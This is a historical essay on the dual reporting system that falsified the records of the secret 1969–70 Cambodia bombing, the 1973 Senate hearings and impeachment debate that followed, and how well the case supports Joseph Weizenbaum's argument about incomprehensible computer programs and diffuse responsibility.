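# Weizenbaum on the Falsified Computer Records of the Secret Cambodia Bombing

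## The secret bombing and its two sets of records, 1969–1970

Joseph Weizenbaum (1923–2008) was a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, best known for ELIZA, a 1966 program that imitated a psychotherapist in typed conversation. In his book *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), he argued that people who trust computer output can lose track of the truth and of who is responsible for it. One of his examples was the secret American bombing of Cambodia in 1969 and 1970. The military's official records, some of them in Pentagon computers, placed the bombing in South Vietnam.

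The campaign, Operation Menu, ran from 18 March 1969 to 26 May 1970. Cambodia had been officially neutral since the 1954 Geneva Conference on Indochina. Its ruler, Prince Norodom Sihanouk, expected North Vietnam to win the war in Vietnam, and he let North Vietnamese troops and the Viet Cong, the Communist guerrillas of the South, keep bases on the Cambodian side of the border. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Shadow War in Cambodia* (2017), there were at least fifteen bases, including one in a salient that came within 33 miles of Saigon. American commanders had long wanted to attack them, but President Lyndon Johnson had refused.

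Richard Nixon, who took office in January 1969, was more willing. In February General Creighton Abrams, the American commander in Vietnam, asked to bomb the Communists' headquarters for the war in the South, which he believed was just inside Cambodia. According to *Air War over South Vietnam*, the official Air Force history of the period, Nixon approved a strike after rockets hit Saigon in late February but cancelled it almost at once. More rockets hit the city on 14 March. Nixon ordered the bombing the next day, and the first bombers flew three days after that.

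The same history gives "some 3,800" B-52 sorties (a sortie is one flight by one aircraft). Air & Space Forces Magazine gives 3,875. The historian Carolyn Eisenberg (2024), in *This Is Not Frivolous, Mr. Chairman*, gives 3,695 "attacks", which may be a different unit. The usual figure for the bombs is 108,823 tons, or about 28 tons per sortie if there were 3,875 sorties. That is believable for a B-52D, which could carry around 30 tons. The United States had bombed Cambodia before Menu, though on a far smaller scale. An Air Force database that *Bombs Over Cambodia* draws on lists strikes there from 1965.

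Nixon's defenders explained the secrecy mainly by Sihanouk's position. If the prince had to acknowledge the raids publicly, he could endorse them and invite North Vietnamese retaliation, or demand that they stop and wreck his improving relations with Washington. In 1968 he had told an American envoy that he would "shut my eyes" if American forces pursued the Viet Cong in unpopulated areas, which was far less than agreeing to fourteen months of B-52 raids. Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, later wrote that the original plan was to acknowledge the first strike once Cambodia or North Vietnam reacted to it. North Vietnam, which denied having any troops in Cambodia, said nothing.

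But Nixon also feared opposition at home, as the U.S. Department of Defense history acknowledges. Whatever the merits of the diplomatic argument, secrecy was more useful against that opposition, because the people being bombed already knew about the raids and the false records were read by Americans. Melvin Laird, the Defense Secretary, favoured the strikes but wanted them made public. General Bruce Palmer, who had held a senior command in Vietnam, wrote afterwards that the reporting system "had nothing to do with keeping the operations secret from the enemy". By the summer of 1969 five members of Congress had learned of the raids, all in party leadership or on the committees for defence and spending, and Laird told a few others on those committees. The rest of Congress and the public did not know.

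### One mission, two accounts

Dual reporting is the practice of keeping two accounts of the same mission, a false one in the normal records and a true one for a few officials. In *Cambodia*, the journalist Seymour Hersh (1983) credits the design to Ray Sitton, an Air Force colonel on the staff of the Joint Chiefs, the heads of the armed services. Hersh adds that Kissinger and his military aide, Alexander Haig, approved it. That last claim calls for some caution, because the magazine The Nation identifies Sitton as Hersh's only source for Kissinger's role in organising the scheme, and Kissinger said that the White House neither ordered any falsification nor knew of it. The mechanics are better established, because the official history and the later Senate testimony of Hal Knight, an Air Force major who supervised radar crews in South Vietnam, agree on nearly all of them.

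A Menu mission began with two requests from Abrams. He sent one through normal channels, for a B-52 strike on a cover target in South Vietnam close to the Cambodian border. Staff officers believed this was the real mission, so they reviewed the request like any other, approved it, and gave it a time over target and an identifying title.

Meanwhile Abrams used a back channel, a restricted message route that bypassed those officers, to request a strike on a base across the border. This second request went to Admiral John McCain, who commanded American forces in the Pacific, and then to the Joint Chiefs, who reviewed the evidence that no Cambodian civilians lived near the target. They passed it to Laird, who could take it to Nixon if the place or timing seemed especially sensitive. Everyone on this route knew the real target, but the Secretary of the Air Force, whose service owned the bombers,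 did not.

With Laird's approval, the Joint Chiefs alerted General Bruce Holloway, head of Strategic Air Command, which operated the B-52s. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, only Holloway and one operations planner at the command knew the secret. Holloway contacted Lieutenant General Alvan Gillem, who commanded the bombers on the Pacific island of Guam. Gillem combined the two requests by giving the Cambodian strike the same identifier and time as the cover target. His planners then drew a course that passed near the cover target and continued to the real one. If bad weather or an equipment failure ruled out the Cambodian strike, the bombers could hit the cover target instead, and the normal record for that night would presumably have been accurate.

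Some of the bombs may have fallen in South Vietnam by design. Hersh wrote that the plan for the first raid sent twelve of the sixty aircraft to real targets there and the other forty-eight to Cambodia. According to the official history, fifty-nine of the sixty hit targets near the Fishhook, a piece of Cambodia that juts into South Vietnam. The sources therefore disagree about how much of the cover story was true that night.

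Gillem's division then briefed the crews as though they were going to South Vietnam. Kissinger had suggested telling the crews nothing more, but was told that the pilots and navigators would see from their instruments that they were over Cambodia. So the commander on Guam briefed those men personally, and the others on board heard only the cover story. Texas Tech University's *Menu*, a short entry in an online archive, states that the pilots did not know either, because the real target lay only a few kilometres from the one they knew about. The official history, which is much more detailed, contradicts this, and it is hard to see how the point about the instruments could be wrong.

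The bombers flew at night and released their bombs on instructions from Combat Skyspot, a network of ground radar stations whose computers guided each aircraft through its final run and calculated the moment of release. The radar crews therefore needed the real coordinates. On the afternoon before a mission, a courier brought them to Knight at Bien Hoa air base in a plain manila envelope. His crews did the calculations, prepared the input tapes for the computer, and sent the new target to the aircraft that night. Hersh mentions four radar sites that received such deliveries. Their staff all knew that the bombs were falling on Cambodia, but none of them reported it publicly until 1973.

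Other radar stations watched the border and normally warned American aircraft that were about to stray across it. An officer from Seventh Air Force, the Saigon headquarters for Air Force operations in Vietnam, had to visit the station that would track the mission and tell the technicians not to give a warning. The technicians also knew about the border crossing, and they left it out of their records.

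After the strike, Knight collected and burned every piece of paper that showed the real location. He completed the strike report, the military record of where and when the bombs had dropped, using the coordinates of the cover target. The radar controllers also submitted a summary of the flight paths the B-52s would have followed if they had gone there. According to Eisenberg, Knight then telephoned an official in Saigon, whose name he did not know, and said, "The ball game is over."

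On Guam the crews went through debriefing as if they had flown over South Vietnam, and a routine message reported their flying hours, the fuel they had burned and the bombs they had dropped. A separate report, sent over secure circuits, described the actual strike to the officials who knew of it. It included a first estimate of the damage, usually a count of secondary explosions, which suggest that a bomb has hit stored munitions. Too many people handled ordinary reconnaissance film to keep the strikes secret, so Abrams depended on a covert unit, the Studies and Observations Group, whose low-flying observation planes provided about 70 percent of the damage assessment.

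The burning troubled Knight not only because it was dishonest but also because it removed a way to check where the bombs had been aimed. He told the senators that he could have picked a town near the real target, typed in its coordinates, and "no one would have known the difference". The true report went to very few people, and the radar calculations they could have checked it against had been burned by morning.

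The cover target also helped the Pentagon's spokesmen. Sitton drafted guidance in case a reporter asked about Cambodia. The spokesman would confirm that B-52s flew routine missions in South Vietnam next to the Cambodian border, say that he had no details, and promise to look into the matter. If the reporter persisted, the spokesman would neither confirm nor deny. Anyone who checked the statement about routine missions against the normal records would have found it correct.

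### The computers' part

Computers at the radar sites worked with the true coordinates, because the bombs had to fall on the right spot, while the Pentagon's computers received false ones. Hersh writes that the results of each mission went into the Pentagon's "secret command and control system" as strikes on South Vietnam. Eisenberg, summarising Knight's evidence, also writes that false information went into the Pentagon's computers while Knight burned the papers. Neither identifies the machines or the people who typed in the reports.

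Most of what those people typed in was true, including the flying hours, the fuel and the bombs. Supply staff used these figures to restock fuel and munitions and to forecast how many spare parts to order, and personnel staff used them to plan crew replacements. The military therefore could not just leave the missions out. Omitting some 3,800 sorties would have left a conspicuous gap between what the depots had issued and what the bombers had apparently used. The cover target lay near the real one, so the hours and fuel looked right for either, and only the location had to be false. Kissinger, in his memoirs, called the arrangement "double bookkeeping".

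So a supply officer could use the computer's figures to plan the next month's bomb deliveries correctly, but an analyst using the same records to find where the bombs had fallen would get the wrong locations, with nothing in the data to raise suspicion. The Pentagon told Congress in an August 1973 report that people with no need to know "could not perceive a difference between Menu and any other sorties".

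The usual checks did not expose the false Menu records. The *THOR Draft Data Dictionary*, a guide to a modern database of American bombing records from the First World War onwards, explains why its compilers expect false entries to be rare. An operations officer or commander reviewed each day's mission reports before they went to the next headquarters, where other officers reviewed them again, and the people who maintained the databases knew enough about events to spot an entry that made no sense. That sort of review catches a mistyped digit or a bomb load too heavy for the aircraft, but a Menu cover target looked entirely plausible. Its request, approval, time and identifier were all genuine, because it was an ordinary mission until the paperwork reached Gillem.

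The accounts are fairly consistent about where the false data entered the records. Knight wrote the cover target's coordinates into the strike report at the radar site, and according to the official history, the radar controllers likewise submitted a false summary. On this evidence, the data was already false when it reached the Pentagon's computers. The *THOR Draft Data Dictionary* places the alteration at Seventh Air Force instead, but this may be the same event, because Seventh Air Force had operational control of the Bien Hoa radar station, although Strategic Air Command staffed it. None of these accounts describes a programmer or operator changing records inside the computer.

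The contents of the Pentagon's files as a whole are less clear. The *THOR Draft Data Dictionary* also says that the correct data went to the Joint Chiefs, and that, in the data examined so far, two databases that originated with the Joint Chiefs, CACTA and SEADAB, seem to hold the true locations of the Menu strikes. Yet in 1973, when a senator asked for a complete record of American bombing in Indochina, the Defense Department sent a classified print-out that showed none in Cambodia before May 1970, according to *The Bombing* (2025), an online repost of a chapter from an older history of the war.

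Both things can be true. The Pentagon may have kept a false file for general use and an accurate one for the Joint Chiefs, or someone may have put the true locations into the databases only after the secret was out. Or the true data may have been there all along, and whoever prepared the print-out left it out. High, Curran and Robinson (2022), in *Electronic Records of the Air War Over Southeast Asia*, tested two of the Joint Chiefs' most commonly used databases and found total tonnages similar to those in existing accounts. This is some evidence that the databases are generally reliable, but a total for the whole war cannot show when the Menu entries were made. The sources don't settle which explanation is right, and the answer affects how much one can blame on the computers. If the print-out came from a false file, the people who sent it could have been passing on in good faith what Knight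 and others had recorded four years earlier. If someone removed the Menu strikes from an accurate file, that person chose in 1973 to deceive the Senate.

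## How the falsification came out, 1973–1974

The bombing itself reached the newspapers within two months. On 9 May 1969 William Beecher, the military correspondent of The New York Times, reported on the front page that B-52s had raided Communist camps and supply dumps in Cambodia, and that Cambodia had not protested. HISTORY.com's *Reporter breaks news of secret bombing in Cambodia* calls his description of the first raid accurate. Beecher cited sources in the Nixon administration, and within hours Kissinger asked FBI director J. Edgar Hoover to find them. The FBI tapped the telephones of thirteen officials and four journalists without warrants, according to Eisenberg, and never caught the leaker.

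Beecher's story had little effect. He had described the raids but not the false records, which still contradicted him. Nixon was confident enough that the bombing would stay secret to deny it on television. When he announced on 30 April 1970 that American troops were entering Cambodia, he said that for five years the United States had not "moved against these enemy sanctuaries", although B-52s had been bombing them for more than thirteen months.

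Hal Knight, the major who had burned the true coordinates at Bien Hoa, exposed the falsification he had taken part in. He had told his superiors of his misgivings, and his commanding officer gave him poor efficiency ratings. He got one of them overturned on appeal, but his career did not recover. *The Bombing*, a chapter of the journalist William Shawcross's history *Sideshow* (1979), states that the Air Force told Knight in October 1972 that it would discharge him. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that he was passed over for promotion and resigned. In December 1972 he wrote to Senator William Proxmire of Wisconsin, a well-known critic of the Pentagon, that the American people "have the right to know how the war has been conducted". Knight plainly had a grievance by then, but the officials who answered him in 1973 hardly ever denied his actions, only his account of what they amounted to.

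Proxmire passed the letter to Harold Hughes of Iowa, who was sceptical about the war and sat on the Senate Armed Services Committee. Hughes did not act on it for some months, partly because muggers had attacked the committee's chairman, John Stennis.

### The figures sent to the Senate

On 28 March 1973 Hughes asked Elliot Richardson, then Secretary of Defense, for the record of American bombing since 1965, and received the classified print-out that left out Menu. Shawcross says Richardson knew about Menu when he sent the print-out. The committee then asked for a declassified version, and that was false too. The Clemson University historian Edwin Moïse notes in an annotated list of the hearings that the committee's volume on military procurement contains monthly figures for the air war, and that the senators were "somewhat annoyed" to learn soon afterwards that the figures were incomplete.

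General George Brown contradicted the Pentagon's account on 12 July. Brown, who had commanded Seventh Air Force throughout Menu, was before the committee for confirmation as Air Force Chief of Staff when Hughes asked him whether the United States had bombed Cambodia before May 1970. Brown asked for a closed session, where he said that it had and agreed that the reports were false. After returning to the Pentagon, he withdrew his admission about the reports in a letter, but the committee had already heard enough to schedule public hearings. The Senate still confirmed him within days.

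The Senate Armed Services Committee's *Bombing in Cambodia* (1973) records those hearings, held from 16 July to 9 August. On the first day, James Schlesinger, the new Defense Secretary, acknowledged the secret raids in a letter to Stuart Symington, the acting chairman. He called the raids "fully authorized" and necessary to protect American troops, according to the chronology in The VVA Veteran (2023), a magazine for Vietnam veterans. Knight testified that he had helped falsify the records of at least two dozen missions.

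Other witnesses showed that the practice went well beyond Knight's radar site. Gerald Greven, a pilot, had seen bomb craters in Cambodia in 1969, but when he reported them, someone told him "with a smile" that his maps were wrong. On 7 August George Moses, a former Air Force intelligence captain, testified that from May 1970 to April 1971 he had followed orders to falsify reports of fighter-bomber strikes. According to a State Department summary of that day's press coverage, the aircraft flew up to 100 miles inside Cambodia while the reports put the strikes in Vietnam. A serving captain, Maurice O'Connell, reluctantly backed him up. The military had also falsified some records of deaths. In *Mum's the War*, the journalist Tad Szulc (1973) reported the Pentagon's announcement that 121 servicemen it had listed as killed in Vietnam had died in Cambodia or Laos.

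Reporters asked why the Pentagon had sent the Senate false statistics only weeks before. Its spokesman, Jerry Friedheim, first called it "a blunder of some magnitude" and said that "we weren't smart enough to foresee" Knight's testimony. He added that he had known at the time that the figures were wrong, and that he regretted it. Five hours later he issued a "clarification", saying that, on further recall, he had learned that the B-52 figures were incomplete only after they went to the committee in June, when the Pentagon was in a "state of flux" between Secretaries of Defense.

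Friedheim did not say in either version that the computer files held only the false account. His first answer amounts to admitting that the Pentagon had expected to get away with it. The second concerns only what Friedheim himself knew, and does not explain why Richardson, who did know, let the March print-out go to the committee. A false file could explain how the wrong figures got onto the paper, but not why officials who knew they were wrong sent them without a correction.

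The best-known remark blaming the computers came from Admiral Thomas Moorer, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs from 1970 to 1974, who spoke of being "slaves to these damned computers". *Incomprehensible Computer Systems*, an MIT master's thesis (Rosenberg, 1980), quotes it from Time magazine of 20 February 1978. Weizenbaum had already used the remark in his book two years before the Time article, so Moorer must have made it earlier, but its original date and setting are uncertain. He may have been explaining the false figures to the senators, which would make the remark the excuse that Friedheim did not offer, or he may have been complaining about computers in general, in which case it is not evidence about Cambodia.

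It would have been a poor excuse, because the Pentagon could produce better figures when it wanted to. In August 1973, within weeks of Knight's testimony, it sent Congress a report with facts and figures on Menu. A 1974 House volume contains monthly sorties and tonnages for each country, compiled by Air Force Brigadier General Raymond Furlong. Moïse calls them the most reliable statistics on the air war he has seen. The true figures, or the material to reconstruct them, had evidently survived Knight's fires, though not necessarily in a computer.

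### Authorised secrecy or falsification

The officials' main defence was that they had kept an authorised secret and falsified nothing. Under military law a charge of falsification depended on an intent to deceive. General Earle Wheeler, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs during Menu, told the committee that there had been no such intent, because the key people in the chain of command knew the truth. Brown made the same argument in his letter, writing that if the reports met all the requirements imposed on them, they were "not intended to deceive those with a security 'need to know'". The Pentagon also maintained in its August report that everyone in the reporting chain had received and reported what he needed to know.

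This argument has some merit. An officer who sends his superiors a true account by another route is not hiding his actions from them, and Knight's superiors had told him what to write. But this means only that the reports did not deceive the people who already knew. Robert Seamans, the Secretary of the Air Force during Menu, and General John Ryan, the retiring Air Force Chief of Staff, both testified on 25 July that no one had informed them of the bombing. The argument is weaker still for the 1973 figures. Hughes's committee oversaw the armed forces and had asked for a classified record, so its members seem to have had as strong a need to know as anyone.

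The senators were less interested in the legal definition. Shawcross writes that Hughes and Symington cared about who had decided to keep an act of war against a neutral country from Congress, and who had told officers to corrupt their reports. Symington said that the executive had obtained the $145 million for the bombing under "false pretenses". On this view, it didn't matter that a handful of generals had accurate reports, because Congress had voted the money without seeing them.

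Officials repeatedly justified the secrecy as protection for Prince Sihanouk. Moorer testified that Kissinger had told him the prince would tolerate secret bombing. But Sihanouk had lost power in March 1970, and as Shawcross points out, no one explained why he still needed protecting in the summer of 1973. Moses's testimony raises the same problem, since he falsified reports for most of a year after the prince's fall.

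The administration refused to declassify most of the important documents, but it did release a November 1969 memo that damaged its case. In it, Wheeler asked Melvin Laird, then Defense Secretary, for more Menu strikes. He wrote that simultaneous strikes in South Vietnam would provide "a credible story for replies to press inquiries", and that the military would assign every Cambodian sortie an alternate target in South Vietnam, "and strike request messages will so indicate". Hughes asked William Clements, the Deputy Secretary of Defense, whether this was a direct order to enter targets that the bombers had not hit. Clements agreed that it was, called it "part of the cover", and confirmed that Laird had signed it. Hughes called the memo the first solid written evidence of instructions to misrepresent where the bombs had fallen.

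Laird held a press conference the next day and refused to let reporters read parts of the memo to him. He said he had authorised "a separate reporting procedure" but not the falsification of any records, and that he had not known about the burning. The memo does not directly contradict his denial about the records, because its sentence about messages concerns the requests sent before a mission, while Knight had falsified the reports that came back afterwards. This is a weak defence, though, since once the request named a target in South Vietnam, a truthful strike report would have contradicted it and exposed the whole arrangement. Laird also insisted that he had not approved the strikes without full discussion "at the highest level of government", which drew attention back to Nixon and Kissinger.

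Kissinger called the false reporting "deplorable" and at first testified to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that the White House had no knowledge of the double bookkeeping. He then added a written statement that Nixon had not known of the dual reporting, but that "it was in fact known" that the Defense Department had developed "special double accounting procedures". He did not specify who knew, but Shawcross reasonably infers that he meant himself or his staff. At his confirmation hearing as Secretary of State that year, a senator asked Kissinger whether he had approved of the secrecy, and he gave a long justification of the attacks. The Intercept (2023) quotes him as insisting that this was "a bombing of North Vietnamese in Cambodia" and not a bombing of Cambodia.

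The evidence ties Nixon more clearly to the secrecy than to the false records. Wheeler testified that Nixon had personally demanded the tightest possible security, while the military had devised the dual reporting. Senior defence officials told Szulc that the president had personally cleared the B-52 sorties. In a 1977 interview with the broadcaster David Frost, Nixon defended the procedure by comparing it to the Allies' efforts to mislead Germany about the Normandy landings. The comparison fails because the Menu records, unlike the Allies' efforts, deceived Americans.

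General Abrams knew of the arrangement directly, having requested both the real and the cover target for each mission, but Shawcross and Air & Space Forces Magazine give his explanations little or no space in their accounts of the hearings. Officials usually answered that the "highest military authorities" had devised the procedures to meet requirements set by "senior civilian authorities". This let soldiers point to the civilians' demand for secrecy while civilians pointed to the soldiers' choice of method. Congress never found out who had started or approved the false reporting. According to The Nation, the investigators also missed Colonel Sitton, whom Hersh later identified as the designer of the false reporting.

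The Air Force had dealt far more harshly with false reports a year earlier. In 1972 Ryan removed General John Lavelle from command of Seventh Air Force after a sergeant wrote to his senator that crews were reporting enemy fire they had not received. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the Air Force's case was that Lavelle had ordered 28 unauthorised strikes on North Vietnam under the guise of "protective reaction", the rule that let escorts attack air defences that threatened American aircraft, and that false reports had then concealed this. The record of the House Armed Services Committee shows that Ryan at first said Lavelle was retiring for health reasons and mentioned "irregularities" only in May. *Examining the Lavelle Affair 54 Years Later* (Clodfelter, 2026), an article in the military journal Joint Force Quarterly, argues that Lavelle was innocent. North Vietnam had linked its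 radars, so Lavelle considered any aircraft over its territory to be under threat, and he told his staff that they could not report "no reaction". The report form, which a computer read from punch cards, offered four kinds of enemy reaction but not radar, so analysts chose antiaircraft fire. Accurate summaries went up the chain as far as Nixon, who said on tape in February 1972 that Abrams could hit missile sites, "period". The tape is good evidence of what Nixon wanted, but at least three of the strikes came before that conversation, and Lavelle's director of operations had told the wing commander to report a reaction whether or not there was one. The Pentagon's general counsel advised in March 1973 that a criminal charge could not succeed where officers had reported the facts correctly to their superiors. Wheeler used essentially the same defence for Menu four months later. Lavelle retired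 two ranks down over 147 sorties, while Brown, whose command had taken part in falsifying the records of some 3,800, became Chief of Staff.

### The impeachment article

By the time Knight testified, Congress was also investigating Watergate, the burglary at the Democratic Party's headquarters and the White House's efforts to cover it up. Hersh reported in July 1973 that some members thought the secret bombing would be "another, perhaps more dangerous, facet" of the scandal. A year later the House Judiciary Committee had to decide whether the bombing was grounds for removing the president.

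The committee approved three articles of impeachment against Nixon, all connected with Watergate. John Conyers of Michigan proposed another, on Cambodia. It accused Nixon of giving Congress "false and misleading statements concerning the existence, scope, and nature" of the bombing, and so undermining its powers to declare war and control spending. Because the charge was deceiving Congress, Conyers did not have to prove that Nixon had designed the false strike reports or even known how they worked.

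Eisenberg writes that nobody on the committee seriously disputed that the administration had deceived Congress. Members argued about whether to impeach Nixon for it. Peter Rodino, the Democratic chairman, wanted Republican votes for the Watergate articles and feared that a fight over Vietnam would lose them, so until the last day he pressed Conyers to drop the proposal. Robert Drinan, a Jesuit priest and Democrat from Massachusetts, objected that the committee should choose articles by the gravity of the offence and not by "whether they will fly". Delbert Latta, an Ohio Republican, replied that in wartime things happen "that you don't put on the front page of every newspaper", and that Nixon had been trying to protect American troops.

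Several members thought it unfair to single Nixon out. Walter Flowers, an Alabama Democrat, said they might as well impeach Lyndon Johnson posthumously. John Seiberling represented the Ohio district that included Kent State University, where National Guardsmen had killed four students after protests against the invasion of Cambodia. He considered Nixon's conduct reprehensible, but would not impeach him for acts that other presidents had committed "with impunity" and for which Congress bore much of the responsibility. He had a point about Congress, since the few members who knew of the raids had not stopped them. But those members could not consent for the rest, and if earlier presidents' impunity was a defence, every later president could use it too.

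On 30 July 1974 the committee rejected the article by 26 votes to 12, with every Republican and nine Democrats against it. Members of the minority wrote that their colleagues had implicitly accepted that any ends a president believes legitimate "justify unconstitutional means". Nixon resigned ten days later, before the full House could vote on the other three articles.

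## What Weizenbaum argued, 1972–1976

Weizenbaum had worked out most of his argument before the false records became public. His article "On the Impact of the Computer on Society" appeared in *Science* in May 1972, seven months before Hal Knight wrote to Senator Proxmire. He later added Cambodia as an example.

Weizenbaum's argument starts with the difference between programs that rest on an explicit theory and programs that merely work. His examples of the better kind were Dendral, a chemistry program, and Mathlab, which did applied mathematics. If Mathlab had no bugs, a user who thought its answer was wrong was disagreeing with a particular piece of mathematics and could argue about it. But governments and armed forces also relied on what Weizenbaum called "enormous patchworks of programming techniques strung together to make them work". These had no underlying theory for a user to dispute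 if he doubted an answer.

In the 1976 book he called such programs incomprehensible, meaning that they were so large and so often patched that nobody understood them as a whole. A team writes the program over many years, and by the time it goes into use most of the original programmers have left or moved on to other work. People then make decisions by rules that no one knows explicitly, and they can't safely change the rules because a substantial change to a program nobody understands will probably break it. Weizenbaum pointed to the operating systems of certain large computers, which nobody liked but which couldn't be dropped because too many people depended on them. He credited the idea to Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, who had warned in 1960 that people might understand a machine only long after it had finished its task, when criticism would come too late.

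He then argued that policy makers had handed their decisions to "a technology they don't understand" while believing they still made them, and that "responsibility has altogether evaporated". Nobody was responsible for "what the machine says" or had a basis for challenging it. When his father invoked the ultimate authority by telling him "it is written", the young Weizenbaum could at least read the text, imagine the person who wrote it, and decide whether he agreed. The Pentagon's systems, by contrast, "have in a very real sense no authors".

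Taken literally, this conflicts with the end of the same article, where Weizenbaum insists that a computer scientist, "like everyone else, is responsible for his actions", and condemns the excuse that someone else will do the work anyway. It makes more sense if he meant that people stop feeling answerable, or that outsiders can no longer tell whom to blame. This is diffuse responsibility, in which many people contribute to an outcome and none is, or feels, answerable for it. On this reading, the people involved are still to blame but no longer recognize it.

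He gave little evidence about the military. He mentioned "target selection systems used in Vietnam" and the Pentagon's war games, but described neither and cited no source. The one failure he documented was a programming error on 11 September 1971 that destroyed 117 weather balloons at once. He added that a similar error could launch nuclear missiles. He also claimed, though he was guessing, that only censorship kept the public from knowing how many such accidents had already happened with other weapons. Fourteen months later the Senate hearings on Cambodia gave him a well-documented case of military secrecy that involved computers, though not a programming error.

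### Cambodia in the 1976 book

*Computer Power and Human Reason* covers much more than war. In the preface, partly reprinted in the magazine *Computers and People* (1976), Weizenbaum wrote that his main arguments were that people differ from machines and that computers ought not to do certain tasks even if they can. He discussed Cambodia in the chapter "Incomprehensible Programs", where he reworked much of the *Science* article.

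In Weizenbaum's account, when Nixon decided to hide the bombing from Congress, someone altered the Pentagon's computers to turn true strike reports from the field into false ones for government leaders. The leaders believed these reports because they came from the computer. Weizenbaum compared this to the ministry in George Orwell's fiction that rewrites the past. He also discussed Admiral Moorer's complaint about being a slave to computers, and concluded that the men who had used the computers to deceive others had ended up deceived themselves.

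With the Cambodia case included, Weizenbaum's argument has four steps. Programs grow until nobody understands them. People who cannot check a program's output have to trust it. Because they don't understand how the program produced it, nobody takes responsibility for it. Eventually, even the people who ordered the computer to be used to deceive others may believe its output.

The last step is new, because in 1972 the trouble came from ignorance. Nobody intended the bad result, since nobody knew what rules the machine was following. In the Cambodia story, somebody lies on purpose, and the computer makes the lie so believable that even the liar is fooled. This is a much stronger claim and needs a different kind of evidence. Weizenbaum would have to show that particular officials knew the truth, ordered the lie, and later came to believe it, not just that the program was hard to understand.

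His other wartime example fits the theory better. Smithsonian magazine's *Why the Computer Scientist Behind the World's First Chatbot Dedicated His Life* quotes his claim that in Vietnam computers "effectively chose which hamlets were to be bombed", while the officers who operated them "had not the slightest idea of what went on inside their machines". If that is true, rules that nobody at the machine understood helped decide who died, and an officer could not have found out why the computer had picked one hamlet over another. In Cambodia, by contrast, people chose the targets, and the false locations reached the Pentagon's computers only after the bombing.

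The Cambodia example is much better documented, thanks to the Senate hearings, but it turns out not to fit Weizenbaum's theory very well. His claim about the hamlets fits the theory but lacks documentation, and it depends heavily on the word "effectively", since an officer presumably still had to order each raid.

His belief that people trust computers too readily came mainly from ELIZA, his imitation psychotherapist. He recalled that his secretary, while trying it out, asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private. In 1976 he wrote that brief contact with the program could cause "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people". In *Schlecht gealtert* ("Badly Aged"), an essay on rereading the book, the historian Philipp Sarasin (2022) objects that Weizenbaum never proved this. That seems fair, because wanting privacy is not a delusion. But even if Weizenbaum was right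 about the delusions, ELIZA was a relatively simple program that he had written himself. On his own account, then, people can trust a program too much even when its author understands it completely.

### The passage and the record

Weizenbaum got the mechanism wrong, as far as anyone can now tell. Knight's strike reports were already false when they reached the Pentagon, so nobody had to alter a program. Weizenbaum may have confused the two routes of the dual reporting and imagined that a computer converted the true account into the false one, when people had written both.

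Weizenbaum could still turn out to be partly right if the Joint Chiefs' databases already held the true locations in 1973. In that case, someone produced the Senate's false print-out from accurate data, which is fairly close to the story he told. Even so, leaving out the Cambodian strikes takes a person who knows what is in the file rather than a program that nobody understands.

If the machines only stored what people typed into them, the case gives little support to the argument about incomprehensible programs. A program that adds up sorties by country is easy to understand, but an analyst in Washington who understood it perfectly would still not have known what Knight was doing at Bien Hoa. The same strike reports in a filing cabinet would have misled him just as thoroughly. Wheeler's memo with Laird's signature also shows that specific people were responsible for the deception.

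The argument might hold if a computer system is defined more broadly. Rosenberg, whose thesis Weizenbaum supervised, counted the people who design, maintain and use a system as part of it. She also treated incomprehensibility as relative to the person. An airline reservation system, for example, might be clear to the clerks who use it every day but very hard to follow for the analysts who try to modify it. By that standard, the Menu records were incomprehensible to a supply officer and to the Secretary of the Air Force. But the patchwork systems Weizenbaum described had grown until nobody understood them, not even their makers, whereas Menu was kept obscure by a few people who understood it well and could have explained it in an afternoon.

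The argument about misplaced trust is stronger. In the Science article, Weizenbaum called a machine autonomous if it runs for long periods on an internal model of the world and not on inputs from the world. His simplest example is a clock, which will keep showing the wrong time if someone sets it wrongly. The Pentagon's bombing file was a model of the air war in roughly this sense. Once it held a false location, events in Cambodia could not correct it unless someone sent in another report. An analyst who took the print-out as knowledge of where the bombs had fallen was trusting it for something it could not provide. That trust is a good example of Weizenbaum's 1972 warning that most of the harm computers might do would come from the "properties people attribute to computers".

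It is harder to show that the computer made people more trusting. The senators had a simpler reason to believe the 1973 print-out, since the Defense Department had sent it in answer to a formal request. A person, not a print-out, told the pilot Gerald Greven that his maps were wrong, which shows that officials could defend the false account without a computer.

The step that Cambodia was supposed to add to Weizenbaum's argument, that the deceivers deceive themselves, has the least support. The people running the campaign had accurate reports of it. The records did mislead some senior officials, such as Robert Seamans and General Ryan, but those officials had not ordered the deception. A weaker version of Weizenbaum's claim is more plausible, that a lie in a database can outlast the people who put it there and mislead their successors. But according to Shawcross, Laird's successor, Elliot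 Richardson, knew the truth.

### The reviewers

Bruce Buchanan, a computer scientist at Stanford, gave the most useful reply to the argument about responsibility. He had worked on Dendral, one of the two programs Weizenbaum had cited as based on explicit theory. His *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) summarized the book as arguing that it is wrong to cause people to be treated as less than whole persons, that computers can never fully understand human problems, and that it is therefore wrong to put computers in charge of human affairs. He thought the first premise was less simple than it looked, since a secret ballot treats voters as anonymous units and everybody is glad of it.

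Buchanan conceded that programs were hard to understand, which he called "a great shortcoming", and that managers had given up some of their responsibility to technology. But he thought the danger lay mostly with poor managers. A competent manager understands the basis for a program's decisions and is able and willing to overrule the program. Programmers could help by writing programs that show their line of reasoning from problem to solution and answer questions about their assumptions. He wanted researchers to work out how a program could give a manager enough information "that he can accept responsibility for its output".

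This is a good answer to the example of the Vietnamese hamlets. An officer who could find out why the computer had chosen a particular hamlet might have found that the reason was bad, and if he bombed the hamlet anyway, he could hardly blame the machine. It would have helped much less with Cambodia. Even if the Pentagon's computers could have explained every figure they printed, the explanation for a raid placed in South Vietnam would have led back to Knight's strike report and stopped there. Buchanan's remedies are for managers who want the right answer, and the people who ran Menu already knew it. Nor was Richardson a poor manager in Buchanan's sense, if he knew that the figures were wrong.

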